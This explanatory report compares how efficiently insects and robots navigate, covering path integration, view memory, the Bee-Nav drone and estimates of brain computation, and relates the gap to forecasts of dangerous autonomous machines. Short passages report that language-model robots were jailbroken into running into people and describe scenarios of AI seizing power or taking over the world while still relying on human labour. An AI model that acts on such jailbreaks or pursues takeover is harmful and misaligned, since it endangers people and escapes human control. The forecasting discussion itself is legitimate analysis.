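# The efficiency gap between animals and robots, and what it implies for forecasts of dangerous autonomous machines

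## What is the efficiency gap, and why might it delay dangerous robots?

Animals control their bodies with very little computation, energy and practice, while robots usually need far more of at least one of these to do comparable things. The efficiency gap is the ratio between what a machine uses and what an animal uses for the same physical skill. Engineers care about the gap because it limits what small robots can do. It also matters for forecasting when autonomous machines might become dangerous, since a large gap looks like a reason to expect such machines later.

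Honeybees forage at average distances ranging from a fraction of a kilometre to several kilometres, with a maximum of about 14 kilometres, according to *Does the waggle dance help honey bees to forage at greater distances*, a University of Sussex study. A bee does this with about a million neurons, and insect brains run on a few milliwatts, as de Croon, Dupeyroux and colleagues (2022) note in *Insect-inspired AI for autonomous robots*. After only one or several short learning flights near the hive, a bee can fly far away and return in an almost straight line.

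Now take a small drone that has to find its way home without satellite positioning. The standard method is simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), in which the drone builds a metric map of its surroundings while working out its own position in it. Despite years of work on making this cheaper, detailed maps still require a high-end laptop or an onboard computer with a graphics processor, write Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*. The most frugal map-building robot they cite gets by on 500 kilobytes of memory, but the area it navigates is four metres by five. (Their own system, Bee-Nav, copies the bee's method instead and needs much less.)

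### Embodied control and what it costs

The bee and the drone both do embodied control, which means they turn sensor readings into body movements in real time, and each movement changes what they sense next. A chatbot doesn't do this, and a factory arm that repeats a fixed motion barely does. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place the newer machines where classical robots and AI agents overlap, though they admit that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing.

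Because the body is part of the control loop, it can do some of the work of controlling movement. Builders of insect-sized flying robots used to control the wing angle actively. When they removed that mechanism and let the wings rotate passively, the robot became lighter and, for the first time at that scale, produced more lift than its weight. Comparing brains with processors can therefore miss part of what makes animals energy-efficient.

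Computation is the resource people quote most often. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A processor that sustains a trillion FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 quadrillion FLOP. Neurons don't do decimal arithmetic, so any FLOP figure for a brain rests on an assumption about how much arithmetic is equivalent to a neuron's activity. Computation here also includes memory, which small robots often run out of first.

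Energy needs the same care about rates and totals. Power is the rate, in watts; energy is the total, in joules, and one watt for one second makes one joule. In 2022 de Croon and colleagues gave 7.5 watts as the draw of the Nvidia TX2, a graphics processor small enough for some drones. Over a twenty-minute flight that comes to 9,000 joules. A brain running at three milliwatts would use 3.6 joules in the same time, a ratio of 2,500. (This compares a chip with a brain. It leaves out motors and muscles, and it doesn't show that the two are doing the same job.)

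The power and energy ratios are the same here only because the times are equal. A chip that draws ten times the power of another but finishes in a hundredth of the time uses a tenth of the energy. A battery has to deliver enough power to run the machine at all, and the energy the machine uses determines how long it can operate before recharging.

Experience is the hardest resource to measure. Sample efficiency describes how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The part of a robot that learns is usually its policy, the function (generally a neural network) that maps what the robot senses to what it does. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure then adjusts it to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

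Trial and error on a real robot is slow, and robots break. Researchers therefore often train a policy in a simulator and then load it onto a physical machine, which is called simulation-to-real transfer. Every simulator leaves out some properties of the real world, so a policy that works in simulation can fail outside it. Roboticists call this the reality gap, and Perlo and colleagues list it among the sources of accidental harm. One remedy is to randomly vary the properties that the simulator may model badly, so that the policy can't depend on their particular values. The size of the gap in experience between animals and robots depends on whether a thousand hours of simulated practice should count the same as a thousand hours in the world.

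Each of these resources should be counted separately for training and for running. Ou and colleagues mostly trained their networks on a laptop on the ground, after the learning flight, and then ran them in the air on a computer the size of a credit card. A developer can also train a network once and copy it to many robots. If 100,000 robots share the results of a million hours of practice, that comes to ten hours per robot. Each bee has to learn the surroundings of its own hive, but it starts life with whatever abilities evolution gave it. Counting evolution's trials as part of the animal's training would change the ratio between robot and animal enormously.

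### Cost and capability

Capability is whether a machine has a skill at all, and efficiency is how few resources it needs for that skill. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement about forecasts depends on the difference.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee compared aeroplanes with birds in a 2026 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). He said that aeroplanes are in some respects much more sophisticated than birds, yet nobody is close to building a literal bird, with a bird's energy efficiency and its ability to land on a branch. Landing on a branch is a capability that aeroplanes lack, whereas their lower energy efficiency doesn't stop them from crossing oceans.

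A machine can also use hardly any computation and not be very capable. For example, the early Roomba vacuum cleaner covered the floor of a room with a random walk inspired by biology, which works well for cleaning floors.

In a small enough robot, though, inefficiency rules out some capabilities entirely. The TX2 weighs 85 grams. De Croon said in Scientific American's *Tiny robot drones learn to navigate the world like honeybees* that Bee-Nav would fit on a drone of 50 or even 30 grams. A 30-gram drone can't use any navigation method that requires a TX2, because the processor weighs more than the aircraft.

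The importance of the gap depends on how much inefficiency a given purpose can tolerate. This tolerance, or slack, is how many times less efficient than an animal a machine can be and still be useful for that purpose. If the gap is 2,500 and the slack is 5,000, the machine is inefficient but still useful. If the slack is only 100, the machine is no use for that purpose until its efficiency improves 25-fold. The same robot can have a lot of slack for a ten-minute errand and almost none for a month outdoors.

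### Which machines count as dangerous?

For forecasting purposes, a dangerous autonomous physical agent is a machine that can do serious physical harm through its own sensing and action. Someone may intend the harm, or it may result from a badly specified goal or a malfunction. This definition covers such different machines that a single date for all of them would mean very little.

The simplest dangerous robots are single-purpose mobile machines that sense, decide and act without an operator. Autonomous weapons are the obvious example, and a UN group of governmental experts spent 2024 to 2026 working on the subject. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft dated 18 December, characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still qualifies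 if a person sets the parameters of the target, or if its user means only to damage objects. The characterization doesn't mention efficiency or any skill beyond finding and attacking targets.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN meeting transcript (2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the agreed definition, whose wording was not yet public. It also reported that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force on their own.

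Civilian machines also belong in this class. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which robots and driving assistants built on language models inherited those models' vulnerability to jailbreaking, the use of prompts to bypass a model's safety rules. An attacker could use such a prompt to make a commercial robot run into people.

General-purpose robots, able to do most human physical work, are much harder to build. As Cotra understands it, manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main shortcoming is their brains, while Lee thinks their hands and durability are also far behind. The danger from general-purpose robots would come mainly from how much of the physical economy might come to depend on them, rather than any one thing they could do. Perlo and colleagues worry that such machines would concentrate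 power in their owners' hands and might even help someone carry out a coup.

Another milestone is a robot population that can maintain and build itself without people, which Cotra called self-sufficient AI in a January 2026 essay. AI systems would meet this test if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died tomorrow. They would have to keep the power plants running and repair the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new power stations to power them. Cotra chose this milestone because it bears on human extinction, since AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also be destroying themselves.

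General-purpose robots and self-sustaining robot populations differ in who builds them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* mainly examines how quickly manufacturers could expand, and mostly leaves out robots that help build more robots. *The industrial explosion* covers that case. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, but self-replicating robots with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour might double in about a year. The one-year figure is a tentative estimate, but it shows why the two kinds of machine need separate forecasts.

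### The argument for later forecasts

In the conversation with Cotra, Lee makes a current version of the efficiency argument. Lee considers energy efficiency, reliability and repair cost a huge obstacle to self-sufficient AI, along with clumsy hands. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery, and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body with the right inputs works for decades. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years.

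That is a difference of about forty years, and efficiency accounts for only some of it. Lee also points to the time it takes to build factories, and to the unwritten knowledge of people who run chip plants. To see how much work the efficiency gap can do by itself, it helps to write the argument out:

- **P1.** Machines pay far more than animals, in computation, energy or experience, for the same physical skill.
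- **P2.** This gap closes slowly.
- **P3.** Dangerous autonomous machines need the gap closed, or most of it.
- **Conclusion.** Dangerous autonomous machines will arrive later than progress in AI software alone would suggest.

Whether the argument should delay a forecast depends on whether the forecast already accounts for the gap. People who forecast from software benchmarks may have left it out, which would give them a reason to predict later dates. But a forecast based on the record of real robots, as Lee's largely is, already includes whatever delay the gap caused in the past, so adding more years for it would count it twice.

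Assessing P1 requires measuring an animal and a machine doing the same job to the same standard, which is difficult. A SLAM map needs far more resources than a bee's memory, but it also lets a robot plan the best route to any place on the map, an ability Bee-Nav deliberately leaves out. Part of the apparent gap may come from that extra ability. The bee's body also has to grow and stay alive as well as navigate. A fair comparison would also require stating whether the measurement includes training, and whether it covers the whole body or only the brain or computer.

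P2 is a claim about trends, so a single measurement can't support it. De Croon and colleagues wrote in 2022 that roboticists could once expect faster chips to close the gap soon, but no longer can because Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is nearing its end. New methods could also narrow the gap. A new method can reduce the resources a task needs by a large factor in one step, and a record of such steps would count against P2. Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy, might count in its favour. Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) gives the example of drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which machines learned to do decades after they could multiply ten-digit numbers.

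Slow adoption is weaker evidence for P2 than it looks, because a business can grow slowly even while the efficiency gap shrinks quickly. Lee wrote about Starship's sidewalk delivery robots six years before the conversation, when they seemed about to become widespread. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots still aren't widespread. Lee suspects the cause is some mixture of reliability, maintenance labour and thin profit margins, and some of that may come from the efficiency gap.

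Supporting P3 requires evidence about slack for each kind of machine separately. That evidence should cover how long the machine has to work between charges, whether its heavy computation can run in a building elsewhere, how many copies the danger requires, and how often they can break. Lee concedes that if an AI civilization needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could get by with robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. Lee's doubt comes from thinking that the true number is vastly larger.

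What the machines would have to do without human help also matters. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Human workers would then do the jobs that robots could not yet do cheaply enough.

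## How do insects navigate with so little brain, and how far have robots copied them?

Finding the way home is one of the few skills on which it looks possible to compare animals and machines fairly, because biologists understand much of how bees and ants do it and roboticists have built machines that copy them. Insects rely mainly on two mechanisms, path integration and view memory. In path integration, the insect keeps track of the way home by adding up the directions and distances it has travelled. This works anywhere, but the errors grow with the length of the trip. In view memory, the insect stores visual impressions of places and uses them to steer towards a goal. Errors don't build up this way, but the method only helps near places the insect has already seen.

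Insects navigate with very small brains. A worker honeybee has about 810,000 neurons in roughly one cubic millimetre, and a fruit fly has around 100,000 (Pfeffer and Wolf, 2020, *Arthropod spatial cognition*). The smallest wasps have 10,000 or fewer, yet they fly, mate and search for hosts. Neuron counts are only a rough guide to ability, because a bigger animal needs more neurons just to serve its bigger eyes and muscles. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a bee's, and part of that difference is due to body size.

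### Path integration

Suppose an insect measures its velocity v, which has a speed and a direction, at regular intervals of length Δt. Its position relative to the nest is then the sum

p = v₁Δt + v₂Δt + … + vₙΔt,

and the way home is −p, an arrow of the same length pointing the other way. The insect doesn't have to remember its route. It only has to keep the running total, which in principle is two numbers, and these take no more memory after ten kilometres than after ten metres.

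Say a bee flies 100 metres east and then 100 metres north. Home now lies to the southwest, at a distance of √(100² + 100²), or about 141 metres. If the bee's heading is off by 3 degrees on the way back, it will miss by 141 × sin 3°, which is about 7 metres. A hive entrance is a few centimetres wide, so view memory has to correct the rest. (A compass that is wrong by the same 3 degrees on both legs does no harm, because the two errors cancel. The damage comes from errors that change along the way.)

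To do the sum, the insect needs its direction and its speed. Many insects get their direction from the sun or the pattern of polarized light in the sky. They get their speed from optic flow, the movement of the image across the eye. When an animal flies at speed v past an object at distance d directly to its side, the object shifts by v/d radians per second. At 2 metres per second, a bush one metre away moves across the view at about 115 degrees per second, and a bush ten metres away at about 11. Optic flow therefore gives speed only relative to distance, so to work out its speed over the ground, a flier must also know or assume its height.

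*An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain* (Stone, Webb and colleagues, 2017) proposes a circuit that could do all this, located in the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain. According to Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Bee brain neuronal network responsible for navigation* (2017), the team used tiny electrodes to record from neurons in nocturnal rainforest bees while showing them a virtual flight, then combined the recordings with data on how the neurons connect.

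Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues (2024) explain the circuit in *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation*. One group of neurons represents the bee's current heading as a pattern of activity over eight directions, 45 degrees apart. A second group combines this pattern with a speed signal from optic flow and accumulates the result.

This amounts to adding vectors, as an idealized version shows. Each of eight cells has a preferred direction and adds up the distance flown multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the bee's heading. After the bee flies 100 metres east, the east cell holds 100, the northeast cell 71 and the north cell 0. After another 100 metres north, the east and north cells both hold 100 and the northeast cell holds 141. The cell with the highest total now gives the bee's direction from home, and that total is the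 straight-line distance. To return, the bee flies the opposite way. If the true direction falls between two cells, the eight values still form a wave that peaks at that direction.

The circuit steers the bee by comparing its current heading with its desired heading and turning it to reduce the difference. Stone and colleagues suggest that this comparison may have come first and that path integration evolved from it. The circuit is still a model, but it fits the anatomy closely.

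### View memory

The classic theory of view memory is the snapshot model. The insect stores one view at the nest and later moves to make its current view more like the stored one. This works only near the nest, since from far away the two views have little in common. An insect could in principle follow a long route by chaining snapshots together, but it would have to decide where to take each one and recognize when it had reached that place again, and modellers found both problems hard.

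*A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity* (Baddeley, Graham and colleagues, 2012) shows how an ant could follow a route without working out where it is. An ant's eyes are fixed in its head and its head hardly turns, so it mostly looks where it is going. A view it remembers from a successful trip home therefore records which way to walk. The simulated ant first goes home by path integration and stores what it sees. On later trips it turns on the spot, finds the direction in which the scene looks most familiar, takes a 10-centimetre step that way and repeats.

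With a perfect memory of stored views, the simulated ant got home on eight of nine attempts. On the ninth, a large tussock filled its field of view and drew it off the route. The method also had a systematic fault. A simulated ant that overshot the nest kept going, because none of its stored views faced back toward the nest. Real ants make short looping walks around the nest before they first go foraging. When Baddeley and colleagues added the views from such a walk, the simulated ant circled the nest instead of running past it.

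Storing every view exactly would take a lot of memory, so a brain presumably uses a method that needs less. *Using an Insect Mushroom Body Circuit to Encode Route Memory* (Ardin, Peng and colleagues, 2016) applies a model of the mushroom bodies, brain structures known mostly for their part in learning smells, to visual memory. The model originally described how fruit flies associate odours, but the same circuit could learn views along an ant's route through natural vegetation. Each view activates only a few of many cells, an arrangement called sparse coding, so different views seldom get mixed up. The circuit can store a view after a single exposure. From these principles, Ardin and colleagues estimated that an ant's mushroom bodies could hold hundreds of independent images.

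It's still not clear that ants do this. *Investigating visual navigation using spiking neural network models* notes that nobody yet knows how visual memories drive an ant's navigation. The models scan many directions at every step, whereas ants turn on the spot only occasionally. Alternatively, the left and right mushroom bodies might each measure how familiar the scene is, and the ant might turn according to which one signals greater familiarity. This would remove the need to scan but require a second copy of the memory.

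### How bodies and movements save computation

In these models the ant turns its body, so its brain never has to rotate an image. De Croon and colleagues give several other examples of movement replacing computation. When an insect turns, everything in view shifts at the same angular speed whatever its distance, so this part of the optic flow contains no distance information. Many flying insects use their neck muscles to keep the head steady while the body turns. The eyes then see mostly the part of the flow that does depend on distance, and the brain has less to subtract. Bumblebees facing a gap move from side to side to see where the edges are, and a drone has similarly moved up and down to find an opening it could fly through.

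Coarse eyesight also helps, because a low-resolution panorama contains little data and small moving objects hardly change it. According to *Opponent processes in visual memories*, steering by familiarity can recover the direction of a goal over tens of metres outdoors, and it is most robust at the low resolution of insect eyes. Being small also makes mistakes less harmful. Honeybees sometimes crash when they land, but they are so light that they don't need control precise enough to prevent it.

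These methods save the insect computation but take extra time and movement. A robot that copies the simplest snapshot method has to fly a short way in four directions and compare the views before each step towards home. For a drone that uses most of its energy to stay in the air, the extra flying could easily use more energy than the computation it avoids.

### What a map costs

SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), the standard robotic method, estimates where the robot is while building a map. The program picks out distinctive points in the camera images and uses their shifts between images to estimate how the camera has moved and where the points are in space. It then adds the points to the map. When the robot returns to a place, the program recognizes it and adjusts the whole map to correct the accumulated drift, a step called loop closure.

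The memory this needs varies widely between programs. Ou and colleagues collected figures for several in the *Peer Review File*, the exchange with referees that Nature published with their 2026 paper on Bee-Nav. OpenVINS used 6,490 megabytes on an office corridor. Basalt used the least memory in the comparison, 108 megabytes, but kept four processors fully busy. NanoSLAM, the 500-kilobyte system mentioned earlier, saves memory by measuring distances with four small lasers instead of storing images. It explored an arena built of cardboard boxes, and the computation it needs grows faster than the distance it covers.

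Ou and colleagues also ran a popular program, ORB-SLAM 2, in one of the halls where they tested Bee-Nav. On a 50-metre flight it used 1,200 megabytes, half of it for the map. The network that guided their drone home in that hall takes up only 3.4 kilobytes, but it needs a camera image as input. At 192 by 1,800 pixels in three colours, the image takes up about a megabyte, even at one byte per value. The map is several hundred times larger than the network and image together, and about 176,000 times larger than the network alone. Ou and colleagues, who count the image, put the difference at three orders of magnitude.

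One referee objected that such comparisons should involve the same task. Many users want the map itself, for surveying or other purposes, or need to know the robot's exact position all the time. Ou and colleagues agreed that their method does only part of what SLAM does, but argued that someone who only wants a robot to go out and come back might well use SLAM for it. That defence seems reasonable for this one job.

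### Route following, and the state of things in 2022

Roboticists had tried insect methods long before Bee-Nav. The wheeled robot Sahabot 2 navigated in the desert using path integration and visual homing in separate experiments. One of the most advanced systems that de Croon and colleagues reviewed in 2022 followed outdoor paths of about 100 metres and needed 3 megabytes of memory per kilometre.

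De Croon and colleagues concluded that no study had yet shown insect-inspired navigation working robustly over longer distances and times in large, real environments. One reason they gave was that biologists were still working out the mechanisms, and the published theories left out parts that a robot needs. Another was that most tests had taken place in simulation or in small laboratory spaces. Researchers also couldn't use the standard recorded datasets, because insect-like methods depend on the robot choosing its own movements, and a recording doesn't respond to them. They proposed judging such methods by how often a robot gets back to within a few metres of its base.

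The same Delft laboratory next published van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon's *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (2024). According to the group's later account in the *Peer Review File*, that system flew 100 metres indoors. It simplified each panoramic image with a Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves, and treated everything in view as equally far away. It could return only by retracing its outward route. This is sensible among dense obstacles, where that route is known to be clear, but wasteful in the open. A drone that searches a field in long sweeps may fly 600 metres and end up only 150 metres from home.

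### How Bee-Nav works

Bee-Nav uses path integration over long distances and view memory for the last few metres. The drone has a panoramic camera, a small downward-facing optical-flow sensor, gyroscopes that measure how fast it turns, and a laser that measures its height, which optic flow alone cannot determine.

The drone begins with a learning flight around its home. It flies widening back-and-forth loops copied from wasps, out to about 2.5 metres in a small arena and 6.3 metres in larger outdoor areas. At each of 36 points it takes a panoramic image and records the direction and distance of home according to path integration. A plain spiral did worse because the same side of the drone always faced home, so the network could learn that home lay in the direction of a part of the drone, such as its antenna. On test images, the average error in direction was 17 degrees after a spiral and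 7 degrees after the wasp-like loops.

A small neural network then learns to predict the home vector from the image. The training is self-supervised, meaning the labels come from the drone's own path integration. To get more examples from a short flight, the software rotates each panorama in one-degree steps, corrects the label to match, and makes a second copy of each rotated image with different brightness and contrast. If the drone takes one image at each point, 36 images become 25,920 training examples. The smaller of the two networks has 868 adjustable numbers and takes up 3.4 kilobytes. The larger has 10,820 and takes up 42.3 kilobytes.

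After training, the drone can fly wherever its task requires. To return, it flies straight to where path integration estimates home to be, then switches to the network. It takes an image, turns in the predicted direction, moves forward by 13% of the predicted distance plus 10 centimetres, and takes another image. If the network predicts that home is 5 metres away, the drone moves 75 centimetres. The steps shrink as it gets closer, so it doesn't overshoot by much.

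The training labels are slightly wrong, since path integration also drifts during the learning flight. This matters little, because a short step brings the drone closer to home as long as its direction is less than 90 degrees off, and most errors in the tests were below 40 degrees. The errors do make its path more winding. Ou and colleagues reanalysed radar tracks of honeybees and found that the bees also fly less directly near the hive, but accept that other causes could produce the same pattern.

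Ou and colleagues also worked out what a network needs to see. Suppose the drone had a compass. Then a single landmark would be enough, because

(landmark − drone) − (landmark − home) = home − drone.

The drone observes the first bracket, the network has learned the second, and the result is the way home. Because the drone doesn't use a compass, it can tell only its distance from a single round tree, and home could be in any direction. Two trees that look different give it a reference direction, the line from one to the other. Very distant landmarks, such as a row of trees on the horizon, help the drone tell which way it is facing, but they can't tell it where it is because their appearance hardly changes as it moves from place to place.

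The scheme depends on path integration bringing the drone back inside the area it has learned. Ou and colleagues simulated 1,000 three-minute search flights with errors like those of their real drone. The learned area had to cover 3.8% of the flight area to catch 99% of the returns. Because area grows with the square of distance, its radius had to be nearly a fifth of the flight area's radius. With path integration as good as that of an earlier flying robot that carried a compass, the learned area could shrink to 0.24% of the flight area, with a radius about a twentieth as long as the flight area's.

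A compass helps so much because it stops heading errors from building up. The drone's gyroscopes measure only turns, so it has to track its heading by adding up those turns, along with the small error in each measurement. After 100 seconds, its heading is off by about 5 degrees on average. A compass measures heading directly, so an error in one reading doesn't carry over to the next. In the model that Ou and colleagues fitted to desert ants, each heading reading has a typical error of 57 degrees, but the ants still get most of the way home because the errors average out.

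### How well it flies

In a 10-by-10-metre arena, the network alone brought the drone to within half a metre of home in all 48 trials. The full procedure, with a learning flight, a trip out and a return, also succeeded on all 17 trips of 30 to 110 metres. These took place in two indoor halls and on a tennis court, some with obstacles.

The hardest site was an open test field of 400 by 500 metres, where the outward flights covered 200 to 600 metres. The drone got home on seven of ten flights, but with so few flights the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. In the main set of tests at this site, it got home on 80% of flights in light wind and 50% in strong wind (mean speeds above 5 metres per second, gusts above 10). On the longest flight, it flew 600 metres out and returned along an almost straight path of about 150 metres, after learning an area only 10 metres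 in radius.

Wind causes problems because the drone has to lean into it, by up to 30 degrees. The horizon in the panorama then bends into a wave, and landmarks appear at the wrong height. The software tries to straighten the image, using either the horizon or the drone's estimate of its own tilt. One referee warned that such corrections can go wrong quickly when the tilt estimate is even slightly off. Sun glare also caused problems. In the failed flights, path integration worked and brought the drone to the edge of the learned area, but the drone had taken no pictures near that point.

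The team also had to prepare the open field. Its natural landmarks were too far away for the robot to home reliably by them alone, so the team laid a pole and two other large objects on the ground near home. Ou and colleagues point out that greenhouse growers similarly place a conspicuous object near a bumblebee nest box when all the rows of plants look alike. A robot could also choose a home with good landmarks, but the open-field result comes from a site that people had made easier to navigate.

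### What the referees objected to

The specialists who refereed the paper asked what the headline figures left out. The first referee found the method "interesting but not strikingly original", since the same group had already published it in simulation, and considered the flights on real drones the main advance. The referee also complained that the first draft stressed the tiny network but hid in the methods section the fact that a laptop did the training, which took up to 30 minutes.

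In reply, Ou and colleagues cut the training time to 10 minutes and tried training on the drone's own computer, both during and after the learning flight. Every version got the drone home in the small arena, though by longer paths than after training on the laptop. All the long flights used the laptop. Relying on it is a minor drawback for a drone that has to land and recharge anyway, as the second referee agreed, but matters more for a machine that must set up a new home far from any other computer.

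The first referee also prompted a change to the abstract, which had originally featured the single 600-metre flight. The referee pointed out that a drone can return straight home after a winding trip mostly through ordinary path integration, and that the real test is how reliably it finds home. The published abstract gives the success rates instead.

The second referee asked why saving a few hundred megabytes mattered when a cheap memory card can store far more. Ou and colleagues answered that the scarce resource is a chip's working memory. They expect their networks to run on a microcontroller with 4.2 megabytes of working memory, but they haven't shown this. The referee also expected the method to work in only a small fraction of possible environments, and wanted a rigorous account of which ones. Ou and colleagues replied that a large enough network can probably find whatever useful landmarks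 there are, and that the drone can check its own training error before it leaves home. After the first revision the referee called the analysis "somewhat underwhelming", which seems fair for a method tested in so few real places. Ou and colleagues then added simulations in other kinds of scenery, and the method succeeded in all of them.

Bee-Nav copies the bee's strategy but not its circuitry. Its networks learn by backpropagation, the standard method in machine learning, which works backwards from each error to adjust every connection. At a referee's request, Ou and colleagues adapted a method based on the mushroom bodies for their simulator and compared it with Bee-Nav. It found home in an open scene, though with long detours, but failed in a cluttered forest even with ten times as many simulated cells. On a standard test of recognizing handwritten digits, the mushroom-body networks got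 about half right, against 80% and 96% for the two Bee-Nav networks. Ou and colleagues did this work under the time limits of a revision, so specialists in the mushroom-body method might have done better.

### What robots still can't copy

Bee-Nav meets the 2022 review's requirement for distance. It has flown hundreds of metres outdoors, and its flights counted as successes only if the drone returned to within half a metre of home, a stricter standard than de Croon and colleagues proposed. It is less clearly robust, because it fails three times in ten on the longest flights. The review also asked for navigation over long periods, and nobody has shown the drone finding the same home for weeks while the light, the plants and the parked cars around it change. Ou and colleagues suggest that it could make a new learning flight when its surroundings have changed, but this would require the network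 to output a measure of its uncertainty, which it doesn't currently do.

Another limit of Bee-Nav is that it can navigate to only one place. Insects can also remember vectors to feeding sites and take shortcuts between sites along paths they have never travelled. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* that small, hypothetical additions to the Stone circuit would be enough for this. Subtracting the first site's vector from the second's gives the shortcut. If one flower patch lies 100 metres east and 100 metres north of the hive, and another lies 50 metres west and 80 metres north, the way from the first to the second is 150 metres west and 20 metres south. Ou and colleagues think this would be easy to add to Bee-Nav with ordinary code and harder with neural networks alone. Researchers still dispute whether bees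 also have something like a real map in their heads.

Insects search when they get lost. *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* (Schwarz, Wystrach and Cheng, 2017) reports that when an experimenter moves ants to unfamiliar ground, they walk some or all of the route given by path integration, then loop around in ever larger circles. Path integration on real machines sometimes fails completely, as the second referee noted, but Bee-Nav has no such fallback, so a drone that ends up well outside its learned area cannot recover.

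Insects also blend path integration with views, relying more on views as they near home, while the drone switches from one to the other at a fixed point. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (Goulard, Heinze and Webb, 2023) identifies a possible benefit of blending. In the model, path integration provides a stable position estimate that the simulated insect can link to noisy or intermittent visual information, which helps it approach a target through clutter and follow a route.

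Bees may have to rely on view memory and searching over a much larger area than robots do. In one experiment that Ou and colleagues cite, bees flew to a feeding site 2,300 metres away that they knew only from other bees' dances, and typically began to search about 200 metres from it. Part of that error comes from the dance. But if path integration on the way home is roughly as inaccurate, a bee's view memory and searching have to cover an area about 200 metres in radius, or some 126,000 square metres. Ou and colleagues say that their tiny networks suffice for areas of 20 to 120 square metres, and that it is an open question how large a network would have to be for an area a thousand times bigger.

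A bee does much more than navigate. In 2022 de Croon and colleagues observed that insect-inspired robots mostly did one thing each, such as landing, avoiding obstacles or tracking a smell to its source. Bee-Nav's drone relies on a separate depth camera or extra lasers to avoid obstacles. The experiment ends once the drone is within half a metre of home, and the drone can't yet recognize a charging station and land on it.

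## Does a bee's brain do more with less computation than a machine?

Bee-Nav's tiny networks do only a small part of what a bee's brain does. To compare the whole brain's computation with a machine's, researchers have to estimate it from what they know about neurons, because they can't count the brain's operations directly. Estimates for a honeybee range from about 10 billion to 10 trillion operations per second. Even with an estimate near the bottom of that range, a bee seems to use more computation than a small image classifier does on a similar task.

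### What a FLOP/s figure for a brain means

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain. That many should be enough with the right software, and better software might need far fewer. The estimate assumes that the computer has enough memory and moves data fast enough, which is often the harder part on real machines.

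One of Carlsmith's methods adds up the cost of simulating the signals between neurons. A neuron fires by sending out a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which crosses synapses to other neurons and changes their voltage. A simulation has to compute the effect of each spike at each synapse, and also work out when each neuron should fire:

FLOP/s = (synapses × firing rate × FLOP per spike at a synapse) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron to determine firing)

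Carlsmith estimates that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, that each spike at a synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP, and that determining when a neuron fires takes 100 to a million FLOP/s. The low end, 1 FLOP per spike, is the amount of computation a connection takes in an artificial neural network. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, Pearlmutter said that a real synapse is more complicated, because its chance of passing on a signal depends on how active it has recently been. But a synapse probably stores very little information, and Pearlmutter thought that allowing 100 FLOP was rather pessimistic. Carlsmith finds totals of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible for a human brain.

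A LessWrong post by guicost, signed Eleni Shor and written during an internship at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applies the same formula to the honeybee. With a billion synapses, a million neurons and values from the middle of Carlsmith's ranges, it gives

10⁹ × 0.3 × 10 = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s for the synapses, and

10⁶ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for the neurons,

or about 13 billion FLOP/s in all. The low ends of the ranges give 200 million and the high ends 1.1 trillion, so the middle figure could be wrong by a factor of nearly 100 in either direction. It also assumes that bee neurons work like human ones. Small animals often see faster changes than large ones do, which suggests that their neurons may fire more often.

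All of these totals are small by the standards of modern hardware. Carlsmith rated the V100, a graphics processor that cost around $10,000 in 2020, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This matches the estimated computation of thousands of bee brains at the middle estimate and about 90 at the highest.

### A bee in a maze and a small image classifier

Ajeya Cotra claimed in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. To check this, guicost looked for a hard visual task that both bees and machines had attempted, and found one in a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

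Each bee flew into a maze with three chambers and saw a sample picture on the wall ahead. It went through a hole in that wall into the second chamber, from which it could see four pictures at the back of the third: a star-shaped flower, a circular flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Each picture had a tube, but only the tube at the picture identical to the sample led to sugar water. Over three days of training, during which each bee earned about 80 rewards, the bees learned to choose the matching picture.

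Zhang and colleagues then changed the four pictures, so that a bee that had seen one landscape had to pick out a different landscape. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They had done no better with identical pictures, so their main difficulty may have been seeing the pictures. guicost estimates that each picture had an effective resolution of only 20 by 20 pixels from where the bees made their choice.

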